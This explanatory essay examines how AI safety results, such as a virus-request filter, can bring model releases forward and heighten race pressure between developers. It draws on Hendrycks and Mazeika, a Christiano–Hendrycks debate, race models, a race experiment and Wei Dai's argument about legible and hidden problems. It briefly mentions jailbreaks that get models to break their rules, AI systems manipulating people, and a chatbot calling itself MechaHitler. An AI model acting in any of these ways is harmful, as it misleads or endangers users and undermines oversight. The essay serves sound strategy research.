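# When AI Safety Research Increases Race Pressure

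## What is the capability externality of a safety result?

Research that makes an AI system safer, or that reveals a danger in it, can also change how capable AI systems become and how soon companies release them. Writers on AI safety call this side effect a capability externality. In a hypothetical case, a company trains a model and finds that it gives usable help to someone who wants to make a dangerous virus. The company's rules forbid releasing the model in that state. Some months later, its safety researchers build a filter that blocks nearly all such requests, and in June the company puts the model on sale. A rival that had planned to spend the summer testing a similar model cuts the tests short and releases it in July.

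Nobody was careless in building the filter, and a malicious customer can do less harm with the filtered model than with the unfiltered one. But the public now has two powerful models earlier than it otherwise would have, and the rival released its model after less testing.

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision behind it. Factory smoke is the textbook example. The researchers who built the filter considered the danger of their own company's model but did not account for the rival's shortened tests. Their filter is a mitigation, which lowers a risk or appears to. The earlier test that exposed the model's knowledge of viruses is a risk finding, which reveals a danger without reducing it. Both are safety results, a term that covers any research output meant to lower or reveal the risk of an AI system, whether a training method,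 a safeguard, an evaluation or a proof of a failure.

The company's rule is a release gate, a condition that a developer or regulator requires a model to meet before further training or release. The rival hurried because of race pressure, the incentive to move faster when someone else may get there first. That pressure grows with the first-mover advantage, the extra gain from releasing a product or reaching a capability before competitors, for instance because early customers rarely switch.

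### Two effects under one name

Technical spillover is the part of a safety result that makes models themselves more capable. The filter in the story had none, because it left the model as capable as before. If the researchers had instead taught the model to check its own reasoning so that it made fewer dangerous mistakes, it would also have become better at chemistry, programming and much else, and any rival who read the paper could have made the same gain.

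A safety result has a deployment effect when it makes release look acceptable and so changes when a company releases a system, how widely, or at what level of capability. This can happen without any improvement in the model, because the effect depends on executives, regulators and customers coming to think that the release is justified or that they can govern the remaining risk.

Technical spillover and deployment effects call for different evidence. A researcher can look for technical spillover by running the model on standard tests before and after the safety work is applied. Those tests can't detect a deployment effect, because it is a change in a company's decision, so the evidence has to come from what companies planned, what they did and why. The deployment effect is the subject here, but technical spillover still matters because one piece of work can produce both. The best-known candidate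 is learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.

### Hendrycks's standard

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses the term "capabilities externalities" for the increases in a model's general capabilities that work on a safety goal can produce as a by-product. (An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential.) In the paper's example, a researcher starts with model A and wants a better score on some safety measure. Model B gets the better score with no change in general capabilities, while model C gets it and also becomes more capable in general. B and C look equally good in a paper that reports only safety scores, but C's effect on overall safety is much less clear, because a more intelligent model can avoid more failures and can also do more damage.

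Their examples come from ordinary research of the time. Training a model on what users prefer tends to make it smarter, because users prefer smarter models, even though the training looks like a way of teaching human values. Truthfulness mixes accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right) and honesty. Greater accuracy is a gain in general capability, so they advise people who want a clear safety gain to work on calibration and honesty. Work that improves capabilities can also improve safety. Pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large amount of data, makes models more accurate and also improves several measures of robustness.

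Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude from this that safety researchers should improve the ratio of safety to general capabilities, and that the more cautious among them should avoid raising general capabilities at all. Meeting this standard requires measuring both the safety goal and something that tracks general capability. Their example is anomaly detection, in which a system flags inputs unlike those it has learned to handle. Ordinary image classifiers that are more accurate on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, also tend to detect anomalies better. A new method therefore adds to safety only if the model detects anomalies better than its accuracy would predict. Otherwise, the model is no safer than the next, more accurate classifier would have been anyway.

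*Pragmatic AI Safety*, a sequence of forum posts co-written by Hendrycks, made minimal capabilities externalities one of its three pillars. It argued that safety research that advances capabilities cannot safely spread to a large research community, even if a single project is defensible. The standard is now taught to students. AI Safety Book's *Safety and General Capabilities* tells them to watch for such side effects and to pursue differential technological development, which means speeding up safety features while slowing the more dangerous developments. Measuring these side effects has remained difficult. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), also co-written by Hendrycks, described the relation between safety benchmarks and general capabilities as still unclear and set out to examine it across the field.

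All of this concerns what a method does to a model, but a method can also affect when the model is deployed. Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper covers this effect in two sentences, as one of several objections to their view. Some people argue that safety work will create a false perception of safety and so cause earlier deployment. They answer that many companies at the time had no credible safety effort, not even a research team, and that the community should guard against a false sense of security in future. In 2022 that was a reasonable order of priorities. But the objection as they state it is too narrow, since the perception need not be false. In the invented case, the filter does what its builders claim, and the model is still released earlier.

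In the same paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika notionally break risk down into hazard × exposure × vulnerability, where the multiplication sign only means that the factors interact. A filter lowers the hazard a model poses, though technical spillover may raise it. An earlier or wider release raises exposure because more people and systems are in contact with the model for longer, even if each use has become less hazardous.

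### The exchange over robustness and honesty

The objection came back within a year in a sharper form. In January 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in an interview that people treat AI capabilities and AI alignment (making a system pursue what its designers intend) as separate directions, when "they're almost the same thing". A reader posted the interview on the forum LessWrong in the week of 16–22 January as *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. In the comments, the researchers Paul Christiano, who had done early work on learning from human feedback, and Dan Hendrycks argued over what this meant for safety work. The comments support both identifications, since one writer replies with passages from *Pragmatic AI Safety* and another participant credits that writer's opponent with the early work on human feedback.

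Christiano did not accept Altman's claim as a defence of building more capable systems faster. But he agreed that much of what helps with safety also makes AI systems more useful, and he thought it was a bad idea to avoid such work for that reason, because researchers would give up realistic approaches to safety and delay adoption only slightly. Hendrycks answered that many topics improve safety without improving general accuracy. He listed most research on adversarial robustness (keeping a model reliable on inputs designed to make it fail), transparency, anomaly detection and, so far, honesty.

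Christiano's reply is the most relevant passage for the deployment effect. He wrote that unreliability is "a major blocker to many applications", so any work that makes practical systems more robust also makes the products more valuable. He disagreed even more strongly about honesty, because systems that confidently state falsehoods were an obstacle to many uses, such as any deployment by Google. The interview offers some support for him. The interviewer, Connie Loizos, told Altman that Google had told its employees the technology was too imperfect to release and could harm the company's reputation. This is a journalist's paraphrase and not a company document, but it describes an informal condition for release that honesty research would help to meet.

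Hendrycks did not accept that a more valuable product is a more capable model. By general capabilities he meant things like reasoning, planning, prediction and efficiency, and he pointed out that work on adversarial robustness lowers accuracy on ImageNet. Christiano himself complained that people were using "capabilities" for anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term, which he found too fuzzy to argue with. Much of the disagreement disappears once technical spillover is distinguished from deployment effects. Hendrycks was right that some robustness and honesty work has little technical spillover, but Christiano was also right that such work removes a commercial obstacle, and if it succeeds in practice it will nearly always have some effect on deployment.

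Hendrycks also conceded, quoting *Pragmatic AI Safety*, that buyers and developers are more likely to deploy systems they regard as safe, so even a pure safety improvement could hasten existential risks. He called this "a very small effect" compared with that of working on capabilities directly, and added that the same objection would apply to any public discussion of AI risk, since that also draws attention and investment to AI. This is a fair warning against treating every side effect as a reason to stop. But capabilities work is an odd comparison, because someone deciding whether to publish a safeguard needs to know how the deployment effect compares with the risk that the safeguard removes, and the passage gives no estimate of either.

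What remained between them was a disagreement about how to choose projects. Hendrycks had said in his first answer that a better ratio of safety to capability was the underlying goal but a poor guide for daily decisions. Researchers are uncertain, they work under competitive pressure and strong incentives to build more powerful models, and they are good at persuading themselves, so they do better to aim for as little capability gain as they can measure. Christiano replied that the ratio was the wrong goal to begin with, and proposed to score a piece of work roughly as

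safety progress − X × acceleration of AI timelines,

where X is the rate at which one trades the one against the other. Take a project that yields 1 unit of safety and no capability, and another that costs the same labour and yields 10 units of safety and 1 of capability. If a unit of capability brings a unit of acceleration, the scores are 1 and 10 − X, and the larger project wins unless X is above 9. A rule that looks only at the ratio of safety to capability always prefers the small, clean one. Neither man put a figure on X.

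Christiano estimated that if a tenth of all researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about side effects, overall progress would speed up by less than 1 per cent. He reasoned that even an extra tenth working directly on capabilities would add perhaps 3 per cent, because adding researchers brings diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on computing power. Safety researchers would add less because they aren't trying to speed things up. Another participant doubted this, arguing that some of the most valuable ideas in AI come from safety researchers, including Christiano. Christiano called his figure a rough argument from first principles, and it deserves no more weight than that. It also measures the progress of the whole field, so a single filter could move one company's launch by half a year without changing that figure.

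### Compared with what?

To claim that a safety result brought a release forward, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened if nobody had produced the result. In the invented case, the model went on sale in June. If the company would otherwise have waited until December, the filter brought the release forward by six months. If investors would have pressured the company into dropping its rule in August, the filter brought the release forward by two months. If the company would have released the model in June anyway, the filter made the product safer without changing the date. And if the company had been ready to release the model without the filter in May, but took a month to fit it, the safety result delayed the release.

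In all four versions the filter comes before the launch, so an observer cannot tell from the order of events which version took place. The observer also has to consider whether the rival would have cut its tests anyway because of a third company, and whether the research would have been done anyway. If another team was eight weeks from the same filter, the researchers who got there first are responsible for eight weeks of its benefits and side effects. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the same kind of baseline for technical spillover when they ask that safety research improve safety by more than "it would have been improved by default".

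A faster release is not a harm in itself either, since people get to use the system sooner, which may matter a great deal for a medical or scientific tool. Altman argued in the interview that companies should release weak and imperfect systems early, while the stakes are still fairly low, so that institutions have time to adjust before stronger ones arrive. The argument suits the company he runs, which sells such systems, but that does not make it wrong. Christiano, who was far more worried about where the technology was heading, thought the date mattered less than how safe AI systems are by the time they reach a given level of capability.

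On that measure, the harm from releasing in June instead of December depends on what the laboratory would have done with the six months. If it would have looked for faults that the filter does not touch, the public has lost that work. Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety, has argued that the faults company leaders cannot easily see are the most likely to go unsolved in this way. If the model would only have sat on a server until a filter was ready, nothing was lost by releasing it early except the summer of tests that the rival then skipped.

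## How does a safety result lead to faster deployment?

In the hypothetical case, the filter led the rival to shorten its tests only through a series of decisions, any of which could have gone differently. The company's safety reviewers accepted the filter, its executives wanted to launch, and the rival's managers decided they could not wait.

A safety result can speed up deployment by removing a fault that kept buyers away, by meeting a condition for release, or by persuading executives that the danger is smaller than they thought. Once a launch looks safe, being first becomes worth more. Rivals then copy the method or hurry their own launches, and an agreement among all the companies to slow down seems less urgent. But the result speeds up a launch only if it removes whatever was holding the launch back. If a company is waiting for both a virus filter and a data centre that opens in September,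 finishing the filter in April doesn't bring the launch forward.

### Faults, gates and fears

A bank will not buy a chatbot that makes up the terms of its customers' accounts, so fixing this gives the developer a reason to launch, as Christiano argued. This holds when buyers can see the fault, when it is bad enough to put them off, and when the fix does not make the product worse in another way. A filter that also blocks honest chemists may lose as many customers as it wins. Buyers also ignore many dangers. Few would reject a software company's model because it knows about viruses, so the filter in the hypothetical case sped up deployment mainly through the company's own rule.

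That rule matters only if the company obeys it, so this effect is strongest at the companies that take their own rules most seriously. The rule also has to require something that the researchers can supply. In a talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger objects to the term "alignment tax" for the extra resources needed to align a system. He thinks it suggests that a developer can pay the tax and then own an aligned system, when many of those resources go into assurance, the work of finding out whether the system is safe. For example, a company that might deploy in April if the rule required only a working filter may have to wait until autumn if it requires good evidence that skilled attackers cannot get round the filter, and the people gathering that evidence may find a new reason to wait.

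Executives may also hold a model back without any written rule, because they fear what it could do. A safety result changes their decision only if that fear was restraining them, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that it was. The paper models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In the model, every player bears the risk of catastrophe, so the risk cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, and even a huge catastrophe deters nobody. The paper uses this to explain why a race continues as the danger grows. By the same logic, a safety result that reduced the danger would not speed the race up.

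*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes instead that a company that speeds up makes a catastrophe more likely. A catastrophe still ruins every company, but with three companies, each counts only a third of the danger it adds, so fear does little to slow them. In the main example, each company puts half of its computing power into capability research and 5 per cent into safety research. The companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. Gan took the example's main targets from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls them illustrative.

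In the model, if safety research became 25 per cent more productive and the companies kept to their pace, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. Instead, they raise the share of computing power that goes to capability research from 50 to 61 per cent, and the risk falls only to 66 per cent. The extra speed uses up about a quarter of the gain, an example of risk compensation (taking more risk because an activity has become safer).

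The companies also speed up, to the fastest pace the model allows, when Gan makes safety research a quarter *less* productive. They delay only to give safety research time to reduce the dangers still ahead. Another month of delay does little if the research is unproductive, or if it is so productive that few dangers remain. So even within this one model, whether a safety result speeds companies up depends on how productive safety research already was.

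### The ditch of danger

Krueger thinks the most dangerous period, which he calls the "ditch of danger" in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, may come when safety research has partly succeeded. Developers have no incentive to deploy a badly aligned system, because it does not do what they want. As its alignment improves, the system starts to do useful work and the incentive to deploy it becomes huge. But it still makes mistakes, nobody understands how it does the work, and it is not yet trustworthy.

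A developer deploys a risky system anyway because most of the possible harm would fall on other people. Krueger calls existential risk an externality and existential safety a common good, which benefits everybody, so nobody has enough reason to pay for it. His example is a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. He would like to say he would refuse to deploy it, but he expects everyone would probably die very quickly if such systems existed.

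Economists use a "statistical value of life" to describe how people trade money against small risks of death. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) uses $10 million as an illustration. At that value, a one-in-a-million risk to the owner's own life costs $10, and the same risk to 8 billion people costs $80 billion, not counting people who might have been born later. The owner therefore weighs a $1 billion profit against a $10 personal cost, even though the cost to everyone is eighty times the profit.

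An owner who reasoned purely like this would have deployed the system even at a much higher risk, without waiting for safety research. The research changes the decision of an owner whose risk limit, say one in a hundred thousand, is too lax for the public but strict enough to have kept the system off the market. If the research cuts the risk from one in ten thousand to one in a million, this owner deploys the system and exposes everyone to a small risk that they did not face while it was unused.

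Some products can't be sold while they are useful but not yet trustworthy. Hospitals will not buy a surgical robot until it is nearly faultless, so its maker has to gain their trust before it can make any sales. Heavy liability for accidents, or a regulator with a stricter limit than the owner's, would have a similar effect on AI. Early deployment is also a problem only if a system becomes useful well before it becomes trustworthy. Krueger makes the argument in a few sentences and doesn't measure this gap for any actual system, so the argument is a reason to expect the problem but not evidence that a particular product has it.

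### Why a safer launch makes it more valuable to be first

Suppose launching first is worth 100 to a company and launching second is worth 40. If its executives think a first launch has a 50 per cent chance of ruining the company, through lawsuits or a ban, launching first is worth 50 on average, only 10 more than launching second. If a safeguard cuts the chance of ruin to 10 per cent, launching first is worth 90 on average, 50 more than launching second.

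The calculation changes if a disaster would ruin both companies regardless of which launched first. Going second is then no safer than going first, so without the safeguard the margin for going first is 30 (half of 100 minus half of 40). If both companies have the safeguard, the margin rises to 54. If only one has it, that company's margin rises to 70, because letting its rival go first would expose it to the rival's 50% chance of disaster. A company therefore has an extra reason to race if its executives believe, as they sincerely can, that it is the only careful one.

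All of this assumes that coming first is worth a great deal. In Gan's main example, a company that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning the commercial prize, compared with a third if all three arrive together. When Gan halves the strength of this effect, the companies put 8 per cent of their computing power into capability research instead of 50, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 per cent. In Polborn's model also, if a small technical edge decides the contest, the players abandon all restraint even when they fear the catastrophe far more than they want to win. If customers can easily switch to whichever model is currently best, a company gains little by hurrying a safe product to market.

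### Do rivals hurry?

Rivals can respond to a launch without rushing. They can copy the safeguard, if the first company has published enough detail and the method works on their own models, or keep to their schedule because they sell to different customers. The worrying response is to launch early with weaker tests, as the rival did in the invented case.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment that put people in a small version of this position. Participants recruited online played in pairs as companies racing for technological supremacy. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance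 of ending after each further round. Whoever had gone furthest won a prize worth £2. A winner who had chosen unsafe development could lose all the money from the game, with a probability that rose with their share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 choices from the second round onwards.

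The data did not support the main predictions, which the researchers had registered in advance. Players who faced a maximum risk of 90 per cent were no more careful than those who faced 60 per cent, and a player's taste for gambling, measured separately, did not predict unsafe choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that when an opponent had chosen unsafe development in the previous round, the odds that a player would choose it were about 2.4 times as high. Falling behind also seemed to matter. If both players had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a third higher for each step by which a player trailed.

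The finding about falling behind gives the paper its title, but it is fragile. It is barely statistically significant when the researchers control for each player's first choice, and not significant when they don't. In the simplest analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development. The response to an opponent's unsafe choice is more robust, but the estimate shrinks by more than half and narrowly misses significance when the researchers account for how reckless each pair was overall. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were bold from the start. Fernández Domingos and Han themselves warn against interpreting these patterns as causal.

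The experiment offers only indirect evidence about the effect of a safety breakthrough, through its comparison of risk levels, because no player received a new safeguard partway through. Players chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time at both higher levels, so lower risk led to only a modest increase in risk-taking. At those average rates, a winner had about a 6 per cent chance of losing everything under the 10 per cent maximum, compared with about 33 per cent under the 60 per cent maximum. However, the researchers added the low-risk group later and recruited a much larger share of its players from South Africa, which weakens the comparison. The danger also threatened only a player's own pay, whereas the worry about AI is that a disaster would hit everyone.

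*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which all firms share the risk of disaster. Firms divide their resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows them down. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety, and AGI is more likely to end in doom when it arrives. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though the expected harm from reaching AGI exceeds the expected benefit. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

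This supports the idea that firms hurry more when there are more of them in the race. But the model varies the number of firms or their resources, and no firm in it discovers a better way to make AI safe. The nearest equivalent is an increase in each firm's resources, because a discovery that makes safety cheaper leaves a firm with more to spend. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but make it safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. If cheaper safety works like extra money, a guess that goes beyond their results, the same safeguard could help when there are two or three firms and do harm when there are ten.

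Whether more rivals mean more danger also depends on the model. In Polborn's earlier solo paper, developers choose how tightly to restrict a risky technology, and the least restricted version determines the danger for everyone. One rival makes a developer more reckless than it would be alone, but further rivals make all of them less reckless. This is because loosening the limits slightly has less effect on who wins in a larger field, while a catastrophe would be just as bad. How much restraint the group can sustain depends only on the developer who cares most about winning. This suggests watching how the least cautious developer responds to a new safeguard, since the others' restraint may depend on that response.

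### The case for slowing down together

A safety result can weaken the case for slowing all developers down by reducing how much the delay would achieve. In Gan's main example, a common rule on every company's pace lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 6 per cent, or by 69 percentage points. If safety research is 25 per cent more productive, the rule lowers the risk by 61 points, and if it is twice as productive, by about 40 points. An opponent could truthfully say that safety research had made the rule less necessary, though in this model the rule would still be well worth having.

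The political effect could be larger than one would expect from these numbers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. It disputes this, partly because racing means giving up some safety for a competitive advantage. That objection will be less persuasive to people who believe researchers have already made speed and safety compatible. A single impressive safeguard might convince a minister of this, even if it addresses only one of many dangers.

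A safety result cannot have prevented an agreement if none was in prospect, and some results make one easier to reach, such as a test that lets rivals check one another's models. But a safety result may also weaken restraint that exists without an agreement. According to UChicago News, the Chicago model implies that competitors should slow down when one firm credibly commits to going more slowly. The response is weaker in Gan's example, where one company adopts the pace of the common rule and its two rivals cut capability research only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. If one company's caution restrains the others at all, a safeguard that ends its caution also frees them to go faster.

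### How many extra releases cancel out a safeguard?

Suppose that each release of a powerful system has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and that a safeguard cuts this to 1 per cent. Suppose also that there would have been one release without the safeguard, and that there are two with it. The chance of at least one disaster is then

1 − 0.99² = 1.99 per cent,

almost exactly what it was before. With three releases it is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97 per cent, and the total risk is about half as large again as it would have been without the safeguard.

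When each release carries a small risk, a safeguard that cuts that risk by some factor allows the number of releases to grow by the same factor without raising the total risk. A safeguard that removes 90 per cent of the risk allows ten times as many releases, while one that removes 10 per cent allows only about 11 per cent more. The worst case is therefore a weak safeguard that only just satisfies a release gate. If the gate would otherwise have stopped the only release, the total risk rises from zero to 1 per cent, and any imperfect safeguard would leave it above zero. Only the system's benefits could then justify the release.

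The risk of disaster also depends on which companies have the safeguard. The table shows the chance of at least one disaster when a second company also releases a system, either because it always planned to or because the first company's launch prompted it to.

| | The rival would have released anyway | The rival releases only because of the first launch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the safeguard | 3.96% (two releases) | 2.00% (one release) |
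| Only the first company has it | 2.98% (two releases) | 2.98% (two releases) |
| Both companies have it | 1.99% (two releases) | 1.99% (two releases) |

If the rival was going to release its system anyway, the safeguard lowers the total risk even when the first company keeps it secret, and lowers it further when both companies use it. If the first launch prompted the rival's release, a secret safeguard raises the total risk by almost half, while a shared one leaves it about the same. Sharing looks better in both cases, as long as it does not bring in a third company that would otherwise have stayed out. A third release with the safeguard brings the total back to 2.97 per cent. The inventor also gives something up by sharing and may want something in return. *The IAEA Solution*, for example, analyses a pact in which a trailing developer agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the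 leader shares other discoveries with it.

These calculations assume that each release carries a separate risk of the same size. Releasing a system six months early adds six months in which something could go wrong, but it doesn't add a whole extra release. If every company relies on the same safeguard, one hidden flaw could make it fail everywhere. In the extreme case, where all the systems fail together or not at all, the chance of a disaster stays at 1 per cent however many companies launch, but the disaster would involve all of their systems.

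## Does fixing the visible problems bring release forward before the hidden ones are solved?

A release gate covers only the dangers that somebody at the company has noticed. Once the virus filter in the hypothetical case allowed the model to pass the gate, the company put it on sale with all its other faults. Wei Dai generalizes from this kind of observation in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) and concludes that solving the best-understood safety problems may do more harm than good.

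Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and government policymakers can see and understand it. A problem is illegible if it is obscure, hard to grasp or in a blind spot that many people share. Legibility really comes in degrees, and Dai treats it as all or nothing only to keep the reasoning simple. Step by step, the argument is:

1. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI system, or to allow its release, while a legible problem looks unsolved to them.
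2. They may well release it while illegible problems remain.
3. So solving a legible problem brings forward the release of very powerful AI and leaves less time for the illegible ones.
4. Work on highly legible problems therefore does little to prevent an existential catastrophe and may make one more likely, much as work on capabilities does.

Solving a hidden problem doesn't have this drawback, because no leader was waiting for the solution. But developers are unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem they can't see. Dai therefore gives the highest priority to making hidden problems visible, and considers this almost as good as solving them.

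The idea came from Dai's puzzling reaction to the news that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to work on alignment. Dai had often called for more philosophers to work on AI safety, yet felt bad on hearing this. Dai decided the reason was a wish for philosophers to work on the problems that companies were missing.

### What leaders can and cannot see

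For most AI companies, the visible problems include a model that helps terrorists build biological weapons or says it wants to cause human extinction. Dai suggested that at Elon Musk's company xAI, the problem most likely to delay a release is probably "wokeness". So a problem's visibility depends on what a company's leader worries about, which may have little to do with how dangerous the problem is.

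Dai was reluctant to give examples of hidden problems, expecting most readers to misunderstand them or dismiss them as unreal. After many requests, Dai published *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of earlier attempts to explain such problems. It includes the risks that AI could give people enough power to corrupt them and that AI systems could manipulate people, whether or not anybody intends it. Another item is that human morality often grows out of status contests, which exaggerate arbitrary parts of our values, so even a system that served those values faithfully could do frightening things. Dai also writes that AI systems will need to be good at philosophy before people can safely rely on them for safety research.

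Dai thinks that some of these problems have become more visible over the years. But the list doesn't establish how dangerous each one is, and one commenter on the original post suspected that people neglect many such problems for good reason. The commenter also asked why most of the philosophical ones couldn't wait until after AGI exists, provided that it is corrigible (it lets people correct it). If they can wait, an early release does much less harm than Dai fears. The commenter accepted that this plan has a difficulty, because somebody has to decide when and how to correct the system, and that person's values may be part of the problem.

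### The same fix with two kinds of leader

Suppose a company's model has a visible fault, with a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if the company releases the model without fixing it. The model also has hidden faults, with a 20 per cent chance of causing one if the model were released today. Researchers find and repair the hidden faults over time, so this risk falls by 3 percentage points a year. They can fix the visible fault by year 2 if they make it a priority, or by year 5 if they don't.

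If the leaders insist on having the fix, the early one moves the release from year 5 to year 2. The risk at release rises from 5 to 14 per cent, as Dai's argument predicts. If the leaders would release the model in year 2 anyway, the total risk without the fix is

1 − 0.90 × 0.86 = 22.6 per cent,

assuming that the two dangers are independent, and the fix lowers it to 14 per cent. The table adds leaders who hold out until year 5 but then lose patience.

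| What the leaders do if there is no early fix | Risk without the early fix | Risk with the fix in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the fix, which arrives in year 5 | 5% | 14% |
| Wait until year 5, then release with the fault still open | 14.5% | 14% |
| Release in year 2 with the fault open | 22.6% | 14% |

The middle row is a reason for caution about the argument. If the leaders stop waiting after three years, the delay is worth no more than the early fix. The early fix does real harm here only if the leaders are willing to wait until somebody has solved the visible problem, or to wait longer than five years.

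Researchers rarely know what their leaders would do. If the only possibilities are the first and last rows, the early fix lowers the expected risk unless there is at least a 49 per cent chance that the leaders would wait. If the hidden risk falls by only 1 point a year, that threshold rises to about 73 per cent, because the extra time achieves less. Dai expects researchers and funders to overlook many of the same problems as leaders do. This adds to the case for working on those problems, but it also weakens Dai's case against fixing the visible ones, because few people would use the extra time to work on the hidden ones. Waiting also achieves less if a rival releases an equally dangerous model in year 2.

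Now suppose researchers convince the leaders in year 2 that the hidden faults are real. Patient leaders will hold the model back until those faults are fixed too, which takes a little under seven years in total. The visible fault no longer determines the release date, so fixing it early does no harm. Impatient leaders will release the model in year 2 anyway, and then only the visible fix lowers the risk. A team that can both fix the visible fault and expose the hidden ones therefore has a reason to do both, and to expose the hidden faults before it finishes the visible fix.

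One participant in the discussion of Dai's post pointed out that exposing a problem changes the value of solving it. Once leaders can see the problem, a solution may speed up release while other problems remain hidden, so safety organisations should be ready to move on. Another replied that problems become visible gradually, and that trying to solve a half-visible problem is probably a good way to help people see it.

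### Would the leaders have waited?

Many commenters disputed the first premise. One called it "the halt assumption" and noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself MechaHitler. A second expected competition to push leaders into releasing a system even if researchers had clearly shown a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. A third compared AI assistants to online software, which companies release early because they can fix it later.

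The most specific objection concerned Carlsmith's new job. A commenter believed the job involved Anthropic's model spec, a document describing how a model should behave, and thought it extremely unlikely that a poor spec would make Anthropic or anyone else slow down. In the commenter's view, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon without Carlsmith, but the spec would be worse. This case fits the last row of the table, where better safety work is purely beneficial.

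Dai answered a similar doubt by rewording the argument. Readers who think that leaders ignore many visible problems can replace "legible safety problems" with "safety problems that are actually likely to gate deployment". The conclusion still follows, but the argument becomes much narrower. A researcher could originally identify the risky projects by asking what leaders understand, but now has to predict what leaders will do, and the same project may be harmful at one company and useful at another. Finding out how often safety problems actually hold back a release requires looking at the record of release decisions.

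The doubt also counts against Dai's recommendation. If leaders ignore the dangers they can see, showing them more dangers will not delay release much, though it may still attract researchers to the problem. Will Petillo, another participant, raised a related concern about the standards society uses to accept a problem as real. Dai later concluded from their exchange that it might be more effective to convince leaders that important problems they cannot see probably exist, so that they stop thinking it is enough to fix the visible ones. This would be hard to write into a release gate, because no test can confirm that a company has no unknown problems left.

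After reading the post, one reader reported caring slightly less about protection against chemical, biological and nuclear threats from AI. The virus filter is one such protection, and it is plausibly a fix that leaders wait for. But the reader's change of mind makes sense only for companies that would hold back a dangerous model until they had the protection. Any other company would sell the model without it, and the model would help people make viruses.

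Dai's argument applies when research solves a visible problem, or when leaders believe that it has. A commenter gave jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules, as an example of a problem that researchers can work on without solving. If they keep finding that attacks succeed and defences fail, their results support a more cautious policy.

### Do visible problems lead to the hidden ones?

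Paul Christiano gives the best-developed defence of work on visible problems. As Dai restates it in a footnote, some hidden problems can be solved only after certain visible ones. For example, researchers may need to learn to align today's models before they can achieve scalable alignment, which means keeping AI systems aligned as they become much more capable. On this view, learning from human feedback was worth developing because it gave researchers knowledge and skill, though Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that such work is not automatically beneficial.

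In response, Dai questions how much scalable alignment depends on the earlier work and how promising the existing approaches to scalable alignment are. Dai also asks Christiano whether there are even less visible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. This second response does not help a researcher who is good at experiments on language models but has no particular talent for metaethics.

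In the worked example, Christiano's defence means that work on the visible fault also makes the hidden risk fall faster. With patient leaders, an early fix is harmless only if the hidden risk falls by 7.5 points a year instead of 3, reaching 5 per cent by year 2. That is demanding, but the required fall is smaller if the leaders are less patient. Christiano's case and the doubts about the halt assumption therefore support each other.

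A problem may also be easiest to solve once it is visible. The commenter who discussed the model spec thought that the most valuable time for safety work is probably just before AI becomes dangerously capable. By then, researchers will be able to demonstrate many problems in "model organisms", models in which they deliberately produce a fault to study it. If researchers had to leave a problem as soon as leaders noticed it, they would stop working on it just as they could start to test solutions.

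Another commenter attributed the disagreement to different expectations about which problems will become obvious on their own. The commenter cited a 2023 talk in which the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris asked what technical research done now would improve the plans of a company close to deploying transformative AI. Someone who expects a danger to become obvious before that point has good reason to prepare a solution in advance. The release of ChatGPT and reports of psychosis among chatbot users have already drawn attention to some dangers. As the commenter understood the argument, Dai doubts that philosophical problems will ever become obvious on their own, in which case a solution prepared in advance may go unused.

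### Does the argument prove too much?

One commenter on Dai's post distrusted its kind of argument, that people should not make a plainly good change because others will respond badly to it. The commenter wrote that the usual reply is that "good things are good", and that a better one is to tackle the bad response directly. Hendrycks had similarly told Christiano that worries about faster deployment would count equally against any public discussion of AI risk.

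A defender of the argument replied that the case against capabilities research has the same pattern. The defender said that a more capable model does no harm until somebody deploys it too soon or fails to secure it, and that people who build such models also say that good things are good. The critic thought capabilities research was different because it directly builds something dangerous. The defender answered that a purely theoretical advance builds nothing and might still be harmful.

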